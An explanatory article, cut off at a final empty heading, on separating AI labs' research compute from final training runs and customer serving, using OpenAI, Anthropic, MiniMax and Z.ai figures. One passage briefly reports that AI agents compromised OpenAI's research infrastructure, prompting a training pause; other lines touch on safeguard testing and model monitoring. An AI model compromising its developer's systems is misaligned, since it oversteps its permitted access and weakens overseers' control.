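# Separating research compute from final training runs and customer serving in AI lab budgets

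## What an AI lab's compute total contains and why the split matters

Compute is the computing work that specialised chips do to build and run AI systems. Analysts measure it in dollars, hours of chip time or arithmetic operations. AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, use compute to run experiments to find better ways of building models, to carry out the final training runs that produce the models they release, and to run finished models for customers and free users. Company accounts and press reports often give totals that mix these uses.

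OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, nearly all of it on chips rented from cloud companies. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which drew on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. Nobody outside the company can tell from the total alone how much went to research. The reports do separate "training" from "research", but where OpenAI drew the line between them is not public. Treating the whole $7 billion as a research budget would overstate research spending, because some of it paid for chips that answered ChatGPT users' questions.

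A lab's total compute is even harder to interpret when it is growing. According to OpenAI disclosures collected in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the electrical capacity of the company's computing fleet grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. The company uses that fleet for research, for training models and for serving around a billion people. OpenAI could now be running three times as many experiments, or hardly any more if new users took up most of the new chips.

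### One model, from first trial to paying customer

Researchers start work on a language model by training miniature versions, changing one thing at a time, such as the mixture of texts or the size of each learning step, and comparing the results. Many of these trials yield nothing useful. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the lab also runs larger trials, often called derisking runs in the industry, before committing to an expensive run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, add two more uses of compute, generating artificial training data and training models that the lab never releases. Trial runs, tests of ideas and unreleased models make up experiment compute, the narrow sense of "research compute".

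The final training run is the one that directly produces a released model. For a modern model, it is a chain of stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes these stages for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learned to predict text from a very large collection. The team then trained it on selected data, and after that extended the length of text it could handle. In post-training, they trained it on worked answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Each stage needed its own experiments before the team could settle on a final configuration, so experiment compute goes into post-training as well as pretraining.

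Before launch, the lab tests the model. OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 model family in July 2026, and according to its announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), automated attempts to get past the safeguards took the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Such testing is neither a training run nor a service to customers, so an analyst has to decide where to count it.

Once the model is released, each answer it gives users takes chip time, which is called serving compute. Unlike a training run, serving has no planned end date and continues for as long as people use the model. In OpenAI's work and coding products, people on the free plan get a mid-sized version of GPT-5.6, and many subscribers can choose the largest one. Outside developers pay by the token, which is a word or part of one. The largest version costs them $5 per million tokens they send and $30 per million it writes.

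Many accounts of AI spending divide all compute into training and inference (running a model to produce output). Denain and Wu object that this leaves out most research. It also misclassifies some research, because labs do a good deal of inference while developing models. Most of the energy used to post-train the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model went to generating attempted answers for reinforcement learning, which Morrison and colleagues describe as functionally identical to running a model for the public at scale. Researchers also use models as coding assistants, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Serving compute covers only the inference that a lab does for customers and free users.

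Company accounts usually combine experiments and final training runs under research and development. R&D compute therefore includes more than experiment compute but less than the company's total, which also covers customer serving. All three uses compete for the same pool of chips. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* recounts a video in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complained that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research.

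### Operations, chip-hours and utilisation

Suppose a researcher rents one Nvidia H800, a chip for training AI models, for ten hours at $2 an hour. The researcher uses 10 GPU-hours (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip) and owes $20. The arithmetic the chip performs is measured separately, in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 0.2. At its peak speed, the H800 performs 989 trillion FLOPs a second, so it would perform about 36 million trillion in ten hours.

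No real job runs at peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and jobs crash and restart. Utilisation, or MFU ("model FLOP utilisation"), is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tests for AI computing systems, applies this definition to chips from several makers. The researcher's ten hours cost $20 at any utilisation, but they yield about 11 million trillion operations at 30% and about 5 million trillion at 15%.

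Low utilisation is normal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for pretraining at a steady speed, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Utilisation tends to be lower in experiments than in final runs. Denain and Wu point to the waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, during which the lab pays for chips that do little. A dollar spent on experiments therefore usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, so a split measured in dollars will differ from the same split in FLOP.

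The units cause some confusion because FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP per second is a speed, but their abbreviations look almost alike. Sources also count operations differently. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Chip makers' specifications and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* count that step as two operations, while some measuring software counts it as one. Combining the work from one source with the peak speed from another can therefore produce an error of a factor of two, even before making any assumption about the lab.

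### Researchers, chips and what limits research

The main reason to measure experiment compute separately is a dispute about what limits AI progress. Economists approach this question with a production function, a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For AI research, the inputs are researchers and experiment compute, and the output is better methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the quality of methods by how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given capability. They also add a newer input, the compute used to run AI systems that do research themselves.

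A final training run applies methods that researchers have already found, while serving customers brings in revenue that may pay for more chips later. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) therefore separate research, training and inference compute, and include only research compute alongside labour in their production function.

An input binds when a shortage of it limits output, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Compute binds if a team has forty promising ideas and enough chips for ten trials a month, because twenty more researchers would mostly lengthen the queue, while more chips would shorten it. Labour binds if a lab's chips stand idle while its three researchers look for ideas worth testing.

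Most labs are somewhere between these two, because people can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu mention that researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose among them better, and try ideas at small scale first. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that take a great deal of compute.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. If chips become much cheaper relative to salaries, a high σ means that labs shift heavily towards chips and use fewer researchers per chip. A low σ means that they keep the proportions almost the same, because extra chips are of little use without people to plan the experiments. A shortage of either input holds research back if σ is below 1, but the other input can largely make up for it if σ is above 1.

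This matters a lot if AI systems multiply research labour many times over while chips stay scarce. If σ is below 1, research speeds up for a while and then approaches a ceiling set by the supply of chips, where adding more AI researchers would achieve almost nothing. Research has no such ceiling if σ is above 1, and keeps getting faster as labour grows. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through several values of σ and shows that the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1 from below. A value only slightly under 1 would therefore allow a very large acceleration before the supply of chips stopped it. A value above 1 is not enough by itself for runaway progress, because Whitfill and Wu add the condition that AI systems must improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

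Forethought doubts that compute will become a bottleneck early, partly because better methods let the same chips run more experiments. One objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and better methods do not increase the number of those because the largest models grow too. Forethought replies that over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is some evidence against the objection, but it compares training runs with the whole world's chips. If the leading labs took a growing share of those chips, their own capacity for large experiments may have shrunk much less than the comparison suggests. Only a figure for experiment compute inside the labs could settle this.

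In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck is mixed. They would like governments to consider requiring data from companies, including a breakdown of each company's R&D spending into people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research.

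### From a total to experiment compute

Companies rarely disclose such a breakdown, so an outside analyst has to work towards it in four steps.

1. Choose the category that fits the question. What limits research is a question about experiment compute. What a model cost to develop is a question about experiments and the final run together, while debates over legal thresholds for training compute usually concern the final run alone.
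2. Split serving from R&D, using whatever the company's accounts or leaked figures allow.
3. Work out what the final training runs cost. This usually means estimating the FLOP that went into each released model, then converting them into dollars with a peak chip speed, a utilisation and a price per GPU-hour.
4. Subtract the final runs from R&D compute. What remains is the estimate of experiment compute, which gives the procedure its name, the residual method.

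When experiment compute is estimated by subtraction, every earlier mistake affects the result. If some serving is left in the R&D figure, the estimate for experiments is too high by the same amount. If the analyst assumes that the final runs reached 30% utilisation when they reached 15%, their estimated cost is half the true value, and the other half is wrongly counted as spending on experiments.

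Counting final training runs as research spending distorts conclusions about what limits AI progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, examines how far extra AI researchers could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on the share of research spending that goes to compute, which Ho and Whitfill guessed because they lacked good data. The larger that share, the less extra researchers can achieve alone. With their guess, all their estimates fell below the level at which AI progress would feed on itself, although their central estimates for three fields of AI had been above it before they accounted for compute. Including final training runs would raise the share further, making compute look like a bigger obstacle even though no lab had changed how it works.

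## Deciding which computing work counts as research

Some of a lab's computing jobs are easy to classify. Testing a new training method on a tiny model is research, and answering a subscriber's question is serving. But many of the largest jobs have more than one purpose, and how an analyst classifies them can change an estimate of experiment compute severalfold.

One way to sort computing jobs is to imagine three labs, each with a single aim, and consider which of them would pay for each job. A job is experiment compute if only a knowledge lab, which wants to learn how to build better models, would pay for it. It belongs with the final training run if only a product lab, which wants to release its next model, would pay for it. It is serving compute if only a service lab, which wants to serve its current users, would pay for it.

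Often two of the labs would pay for the same job. In that case, the job is classified by what it produces. It is experiment compute if it produces a finding that guides later decisions, and part of the final run if it produces training data or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) for a released model.

The rule sorts jobs by purpose, because two jobs with different purposes can look identical from outside. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its chips kept running reinforcement learning on its Astra models, but most of that work up to August 6 tested new safety and security measures. An outsider who saw only the model and the type of job would probably have counted this work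 towards a final training run.

### Hard cases

| Work | Which lab would still buy it | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs that prepare a final run | Knowledge lab and product lab | Experiment compute, since they leave a decision and no released weights |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Whichever lab would have bought a successful run | Experiment compute, except crashed stretches of a run that did lead to a release |
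| Unreleased models | Knowledge lab, often product lab too | Experiment compute, unless the lab sold the model privately |
| Synthetic data (text or other training material that a model generates) | Mostly product lab | Final run if a released model trained on it, otherwise experiment compute |
| Text generation inside reinforcement learning | Whichever lab would buy the surrounding run | The same category as the surrounding run |
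| Evaluations that compare research ideas | Knowledge lab | Experiment compute |
| Safety tests before a launch | Product lab | With the final run, as a cost of release |
| Small models distilled for cheap serving | Product lab and service lab | Final run of the small model |
| Free users | Service lab | Serving compute |
| Reserved chips standing idle | Whichever lab needed the reserve | The use the lab reserved them for |
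| Coding agents that researchers use | Knowledge lab and product lab | A separate line |

A training run can change category after the lab has paid for it. While the lab expects to release the model, the cost looks like that of a final run. If the lab cancels the release, the same chip-hours become experiment compute because they produced no released model. An estimate for a single year can therefore change when a launch slips or fails, even though the lab's spending stays the same.

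Denain and Wu's estimates of final training runs leave out models that labs sell without announcing them. They think the omission matters little, because the labs in their sample probably either released their largest models or built the unannounced ones with a little extra training on a released model. When a lab releases both a base model and a version with further training, Denain and Wu count the base model's compute only once.

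Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that generated synthetic data for it. Under the sorting rule, the answer depends on why the lab trained the larger model. If the lab would have trained it anyway, only the compute for generating the data belongs to the small model. If the larger model had no other use, the product lab would have bought its training compute solely for the small model, so the small model's full cost should include it.

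Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model is faster and cheaper to run, so a lab that serves customers would pay for the training. That training still counts as a final run because it produces weights that the lab releases, though someone studying the profit on each answer might reasonably treat it as an investment in serving.

The residual method handles some of these cases badly. It counts data generation and launch tests as experiment compute because the calculation of training compute leaves them out. The error may be small for launch tests. The automated safety testing of GPT-5.6 took about 700,000 A100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour, while the company spends billions on compute. The error could be much larger for synthetic data, since a lab may generate many times more text than it keeps.

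A lab pays for its chips even when they are idle. The cost of chips waiting for the next experiment counts as research, while the cost of spare capacity kept for the busiest hour of the day counts as serving. If researchers run experiments on the spare serving chips overnight, those hours count as experiment compute.

Labs can move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra, and the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the following week. According to OpenAI, other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. These figures cover only one kind of research work, but they suggest that an analyst cannot label a cluster "research" or "product" once and rely on the label for a year.

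Published figures are rarely detailed enough to sort computing work this finely. Epoch AI, for example, divides the compute spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai only into R&D and non-R&D.

### What a final run teaches

A final training run produces a model to sell, and it also shows researchers whether methods that worked in small trials still work at full size. No calculation divides the run's cost between these two results in a uniquely correct way. Wool and meat, which economists call joint products because one process makes both, present the same problem. A sheep farmer who sells both cannot say how much of the feed bill paid for the wool.

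Let E be experiment compute, F the compute for final runs, and λ (lambda) the fraction of F that an analyst counts as research. Then:

research compute = E + λF

λ is the share of the final training run counted as research. Setting it to 0 ignores what the lab learned from the run, while setting it to 1 counts the whole run, although most of it may have gone into carrying out a plan the lab had already settled on.

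The choice of λ, the share of final-run spending counted as research, matters more when final runs take up more of the compute budget. If a lab spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on final runs, its research compute is between $90 million and $100 million, so λ hardly matters. If the lab spends $50 million on each, the range is $50 million to $100 million, and the choice of λ can double the estimate.

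To see what a value of λ between 0 and 1 means, suppose the imaginary knowledge lab could learn everything useful from a $10 million run by stopping after the first $3 million. Then λ is 0.3, and the lab with $90 million of experiments has $93 million of research compute. An outsider is unlikely to be able to measure λ, because it depends on what the lab's researchers already knew. Calculating the result with λ at 0 and at 1 is more honest than choosing a fraction that looks precise.

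GPT-4.5 is hard to classify as either research or a final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built it as an attempt at GPT-5, and that the model eventually released under that name used less training compute. By then, OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training than from more pretraining. If the GPT-4.5 run helped convince OpenAI of this, part of its cost paid for a research result. No public source reports how much the run influenced the decision to favor post-training.

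To study what limits research, it is better to start with λ = 0, which excludes final runs, since a final run mostly applies ideas that have already passed their tests. The analyst should then repeat the calculation with λ = 1, which counts final runs as research. If compute looks like the bottleneck only in the second calculation, that conclusion comes from how final runs were classified.

The cost of developing a model includes all of E and F, so it does not depend on λ. For a competitor copying the model, the cost may be closer to F alone. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns from the leaders what works could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost, because it can skip much of the exploration.

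The choice of which compute to count can reverse a trend. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Yet Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Those figures are rough because they come from press reports of OpenAI's projections, but the two measures would still move in opposite directions if spending grew considerably less.

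### AI agents that do researchers' work

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with limited supervision. When a researcher uses one, the cost is chip time, so it appears under compute. A year earlier, a colleague would often have done the same work. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now post in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments.

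*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at API prices, which are what outside developers pay for the same models. The monthly doubling is a recent rate, estimated with breakpoint fits, which look for a date when a trend changed and estimate the growth before and after it separately. Using API prices makes different models comparable, but it does not give OpenAI's actual costs, since the prices include whatever margin the company earns. Switching to a more expensive model would also raise the total even if the agents produced no more text. But if chips are so scarce that internal use displaces paying customers, the API price is a fair measure of what OpenAI gives up.

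Spending on AI agents is already large enough to affect a research budget. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen (2026) put the highest bills at up to $23,000 a day in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. For comparison, an employee who costs $1 million a year costs $4,000 per working day. OpenAI's figures cover everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so they don't measure what scientists alone spend.

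The apparent split between labour and compute in a research budget depends on how an analyst classifies spending on coding agents. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on research staff, $40 million on compute for experiments and $5 million on coding agents. Compute makes up 82% of the research budget if the agents count as compute, and 73% if they count as labour.

AI agents that do research can stand in for people, which is a reason to count them as labour, but they also use chips that could have run experiments. Either category alone would hide one of these facts, so agents are better given a separate line. Cunningham and colleagues similarly treat AI systems that do research as a separate input. If an agent writes and launches a trial run, the compute used to generate its text goes on the agent line and the trial goes under experiment compute.

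Counting agents as labour also requires a way to convert their work into human work. OpenAI measured 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The agents did not necessarily do three times as much useful work. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

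### Dollars, chip-hours or operations

The split between experiments and final runs can depend on the unit of measurement, even after an analyst has sorted every job correctly. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on R&D compute, $90 million on experiments and $10 million on final runs. If it rents identical chips at $2 an hour, it gets 45 million GPU-hours for experiments and 5 million for final runs. Because every GPU-hour costs the same, the experiment share, θ, is 90% in both dollars and GPU-hours.

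If final runs reach 30% utilisation and experiments only 15%, each experiment hour yields half as many operations as a final-run hour. With H800 chips, experiments then perform about 24 trillion trillion FLOPs and final runs about 5.3 trillion trillion. Experiments therefore account for 82% of the FLOPs, but still 90% of the spending.

The same calculation works for any lab. If s is the experiment share in dollars, and r is the number of FLOPs that a dollar buys in experiments divided by the number it buys in final runs, then:

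experiment share in FLOP = sr / (sr + 1 − s)

If experiments take 90% of spending, they account for 75% of the FLOP when their utilisation is one third that of final runs, and 60% when it is one sixth. Their utilisation would have to be one ninth that of final runs before the two did equal amounts of arithmetic, so experiments would still account for most of the FLOP despite quite large differences in utilisation. If experiments take only 60% of spending, their share of the FLOP drops below half once their utilisation is less than two thirds that of final runs.

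Dollars suit questions about budgets and are the only one of these units that can be compared directly with salaries. But prices change, so a lab that negotiates a discount spends less on compute without running fewer experiments.

GPU-hours are a better measure than FLOPs for studying how uses compete for a fixed fleet of chips. A badly organised experiment keeps a chip from other users just as much as an efficient training run does, and a count of FLOPs would miss this. But chips differ in computing power, and the mix changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average TPU shipped in the third quarter therefore had about a fifth more computing power than one shipped in the second. To account for such differences,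 Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* converts developers' fleets into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

FLOP is the natural unit for the size of a training run, but it works less well for text generation, which is part of reinforcement learning, synthetic data production and the use of coding agents. To produce each token, a chip has to load the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Tracking only FLOP would therefore miss much of the growth in what chips can do for automated research.

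### The categories in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes very rapid AI progress over the following years. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), divides a leading AI company's compute into six uses. It estimates each use's share for OpenAI in 2024 and projects the shares in later years for whichever company leads.

| Dean's category | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | Place under the sorting rule |
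|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | Final runs, and possibly large runs that led to no release |
| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 20% | 22% | Final runs or experiments, depending on the use of the data |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | Experiment compute |
| Research automation | 1% | 4% | 6% | AI agents, on a separate line |
| External deployment | 33% | 28% | 13% | Serving compute |
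| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% | Serving, or the agent line for checks on research agents |

The categories are useful because they separate jobs that company accounts usually combine. Synthetic data has its own row, so a reader can move it into experiments or final runs and see what difference that makes. Research automation covers running AI systems that help with research, while the trials they propose count as research experiments. Monitoring means using a model that needs less compute to check what other models read and write. Dean assumes that the checking model needs a tenth as much compute to run and examines half of the text, so monitoring takes about a twentieth of the compute that the monitored models use.

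The percentages deserve much less trust. Dean describes this part of the forecast as "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the 2024 figure for training runs is hard to reconstruct. Dean estimates that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents that year, so a 40% share means 100,000 chips in use all year. Dean supports this share with a pretraining run on 100,000 chips for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months, but together these account for only about 54% of it. Either the 40% includes a good deal of other training, some of which would count as experiments under the sorting rule, or it is too high.

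The 2024 column also conflicts with later evidence. Training runs take 40 of the 65 percentage points that remain after external deployment and monitoring, or more than 60% of R&D compute. Denain and Wu found from reported spending that final training runs took less than half of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A broader definition of "training runs" might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

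The joint-product problem is severe in Dean's figures. Research accounts for 4% of the company's 2024 compute if only experiments count, but 44% if the entire training row counts too. Compute used for synthetic data would still have to be classified.

The projected jump in experiments to 35% by late 2027 assumes that compute will increasingly limit research. Dean expects AI systems to make research labour abundant, leaving experiment compute as an increasingly important bottleneck, and so gives experiments a growing share of the chips. Research automation stays at 6% because more automated researchers would have too few chips for their experiments. The forecast is not evidence that compute limits research, because Dean assumed this to produce the shares.

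## Splitting customer serving from R&D in company accounts

A company can group the costs in its accounts by function or by type. Grouping by function sorts costs into cost of revenue (what the company spends to deliver its product to customers), R&D, sales and marketing, and administration. Grouping by type sorts them by what the company bought, such as compute or staff time. Only accounts grouped by function separate customer serving from research, and even those often combine the chips researchers use with the researchers' pay.

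Suppose a lab spends $100 million in a year:

| $ million | Compute | Staff | Total by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| R&D | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Sales | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total by type | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The table's right-hand column shows that R&D cost $70 million, and its bottom row shows that compute cost $60 million. These totals don't show how much of the R&D spending paid for chips or how much of the compute served customers. Readers can find the $40 million spent on R&D compute only if the company also publishes the individual cells.

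### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese AI developers have published the inside of the table. MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each had to release a prospectus, a document that sets out a company's business and finances for investors. Epoch AI collected these figures from the two documents:

| $ million | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
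|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |

R&D accounted for 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's. Calculating these shares requires no assumption about profit margins, so they are the best evidence available on how any lab divides its compute between R&D and serving. However, the companies' accountants had to classify borderline cases, and their rules may differ from the sorting rule set out earlier.

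The percentages are a poor guide to larger labs. Z.ai spent almost $7 on R&D compute for every dollar of revenue, and MiniMax spent $2.70. A lab with few customers needs little compute to serve them, so it uses nearly all of its chips for R&D.

The two companies also differed in how much they spent on serving compute per dollar of revenue, with MiniMax spending 72 cents and Z.ai 33 cents. An analyst who used Z.ai's ratio to estimate MiniMax's spending on serving compute would have arrived at about $18 million, less than half the true amount.

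### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them in June 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The net loss was $60.4 billion, but the extra $40 billion or so came mainly from changes in the value of financial instruments. That difference has nothing to do with chips, so an analyst of compute should start from operating costs.

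The accounts include a line for cost of revenue, so they group at least some costs by function. About 81% of that line went to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute. In total, close to half of OpenAI's costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft. That is near the $16.3 billion of cloud compute spending in 2025 that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes from press reports. The match only loosely supports the compute figure, because payments to Microsoft can include things other than compute and exclude chips rented from other suppliers.

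Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, or 74% of the $6.8 billion total. It projected $9 billion for R&D compute in 2025, which would be 55% of a $16.3 billion total.

Spending on R&D compute grew by about 80%, even as its share fell. Spending on serving grew about fourfold, from $1.8 billion to $7.3 billion. The four figures behind these growth rates depend on leaked documents, and one is a projection, so serving could easily have grown threefold or fivefold.

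The same shares help show whether OpenAI's tripled electrical capacity went to experiments or to new users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If R&D had 74% of the first fleet and half of the second, its computing power roughly tripled, from about 286,000 H100 equivalents to about 870,000, even though new users also took a great many chips. This calculation applies shares of a whole year's spending to fleets at the year's end. If serving grew fastest in the last months of 2025, R&D had fewer chips by December than estimated here.

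### Anthropic's compute line

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the American equivalent of the Hong Kong prospectuses. A November 2 amendment added third-quarter results. The 2025 results are audited, but the 2026 results are not. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* on November 17, so anyone using the figures should note which version they come from.

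The expenses that analysts have drawn from these filings are grouped by type. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figure for the first half of 2026, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. Combining them with the reported growth rates gives the following picture:

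| $ billion | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.59 | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.33 | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 0.63 | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

The compute line combines serving with R&D. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calls the rise in revenue per dollar of compute an improvement in Anthropic's economics, but notes that the figures include the cost of training new models. The ratio would rise if Anthropic served each customer more cheaply, or if it sold more and let R&D grow slowly. The ratio alone doesn't show which happened, though the two explanations have opposite implications for research. Sacra similarly warns that the ratio "does not establish a gross margin".

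Staff costs also mix research with other work. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in share-based pay, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Dividing the compute line by the personnel line gives almost $6 of compute for every dollar of staff. But the compute line includes chips that served customers, and a personnel line reported by type includes sales staff. The ratio therefore describes the whole company and should not be used in a production function for research.

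### The margin method

When a company does not publish its serving costs, an analyst can often estimate them from its gross margin. Gross margin is the fraction of revenue left after paying the cost of revenue. With R for revenue and g for gross margin:

serving cost = R × (1 − g)

If C is the company's total compute spending, and nearly all the cost of revenue is compute, then:

R&D compute = C − R × (1 − g)

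Epoch AI used the margin method to estimate Anthropic's serving costs in 2025. *The Information* had reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which puts serving costs at $4.5 billion × 0.6, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI took its R&D figure directly from *The Information*'s report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, taking "training" to mean all R&D compute. The two parts add up to $6.8 billion, of which R&D is 60%.

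Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports an audited figure of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier total was 7% too low, which is a good result for an estimate made from leaks, especially as "infrastructure" may include costs other than chip time.

The test is much less informative about the split, because the missing $0.53 billion could belong to either side. R&D's share would be 56% if all of it went to serving and 63% if all of it went to R&D. If *The Information* was right about the $4.1 billion for R&D, and the rest of the audited line was serving, serving cost about $3.2 billion. That implies a margin near 30%, rather than the reported 40%.

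The estimate was less accurate for costs other than compute. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses at $9.7 billion by adding revenue to a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Kanchwala reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so expenses exceeded $12.5 billion. Compute accounts for only about half a billion dollars of the gap. It therefore made up about 58% of expenses, while Epoch AI's figures imply 70%. The gap may be partly because companies often leave share-based pay out of the losses they project for investors. The error in other costs would have misled someone comparing compute with labour far more than the error in compute.

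### What the 2026 figures rule out

The margin method requires knowing a company's margin, and many people hoped the filing would disclose Anthropic's. Before the filing became public, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said the margin was their main interest.

The headline figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published in *The Information*, cannot go straight into the formula, because companies and journalists define "margin" differently. It could cover the whole business, sales through one channel, or only paying users, and it could leave out the fees that cloud partners keep. The formula gives the right answer only if the margin deducts the full cost of serving from the full revenue. A narrower margin will usually understate the cost of serving and overstate R&D.

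Even without a margin figure, total compute spending puts an upper limit on what a company spent on serving customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, so serving compute took at most 48% of revenue, and less if any of that compute went to research.

That limit casts doubt on an earlier estimate. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, inferred from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter was about 44%. At that margin, the cost of revenue would have been about $6.5 billion, but Anthropic spent only about $5.6 billion on all compute. Either the margin was higher, or the cost of revenue included at least $0.9 billion of something other than compute. The same check would not have ruled out any positive margin for 2025, because Anthropic spent more on compute that year than it earned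 in revenue.

Within the limit, a small change in the margin makes a large difference to R&D. For the third quarter of 2026, with revenue of $16.96 billion and compute of $9.86 billion, the formula gives:

| Assumed gross margin | Serving, $ billion | R&D, $ billion | R&D share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 60% | 6.8 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 70% | 5.1 | 4.8 | 48% |
| 80% | 3.4 | 6.5 | 66% |

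Raising the margin by ten points moves $1.7 billion from serving to R&D. In 2025, ten points moved less than $0.5 billion of a $7.33 billion compute bill. The method gets less reliable as a lab's revenue grows relative to its compute, because R&D becomes a smaller difference between two large numbers.

### Free users and cloud partners

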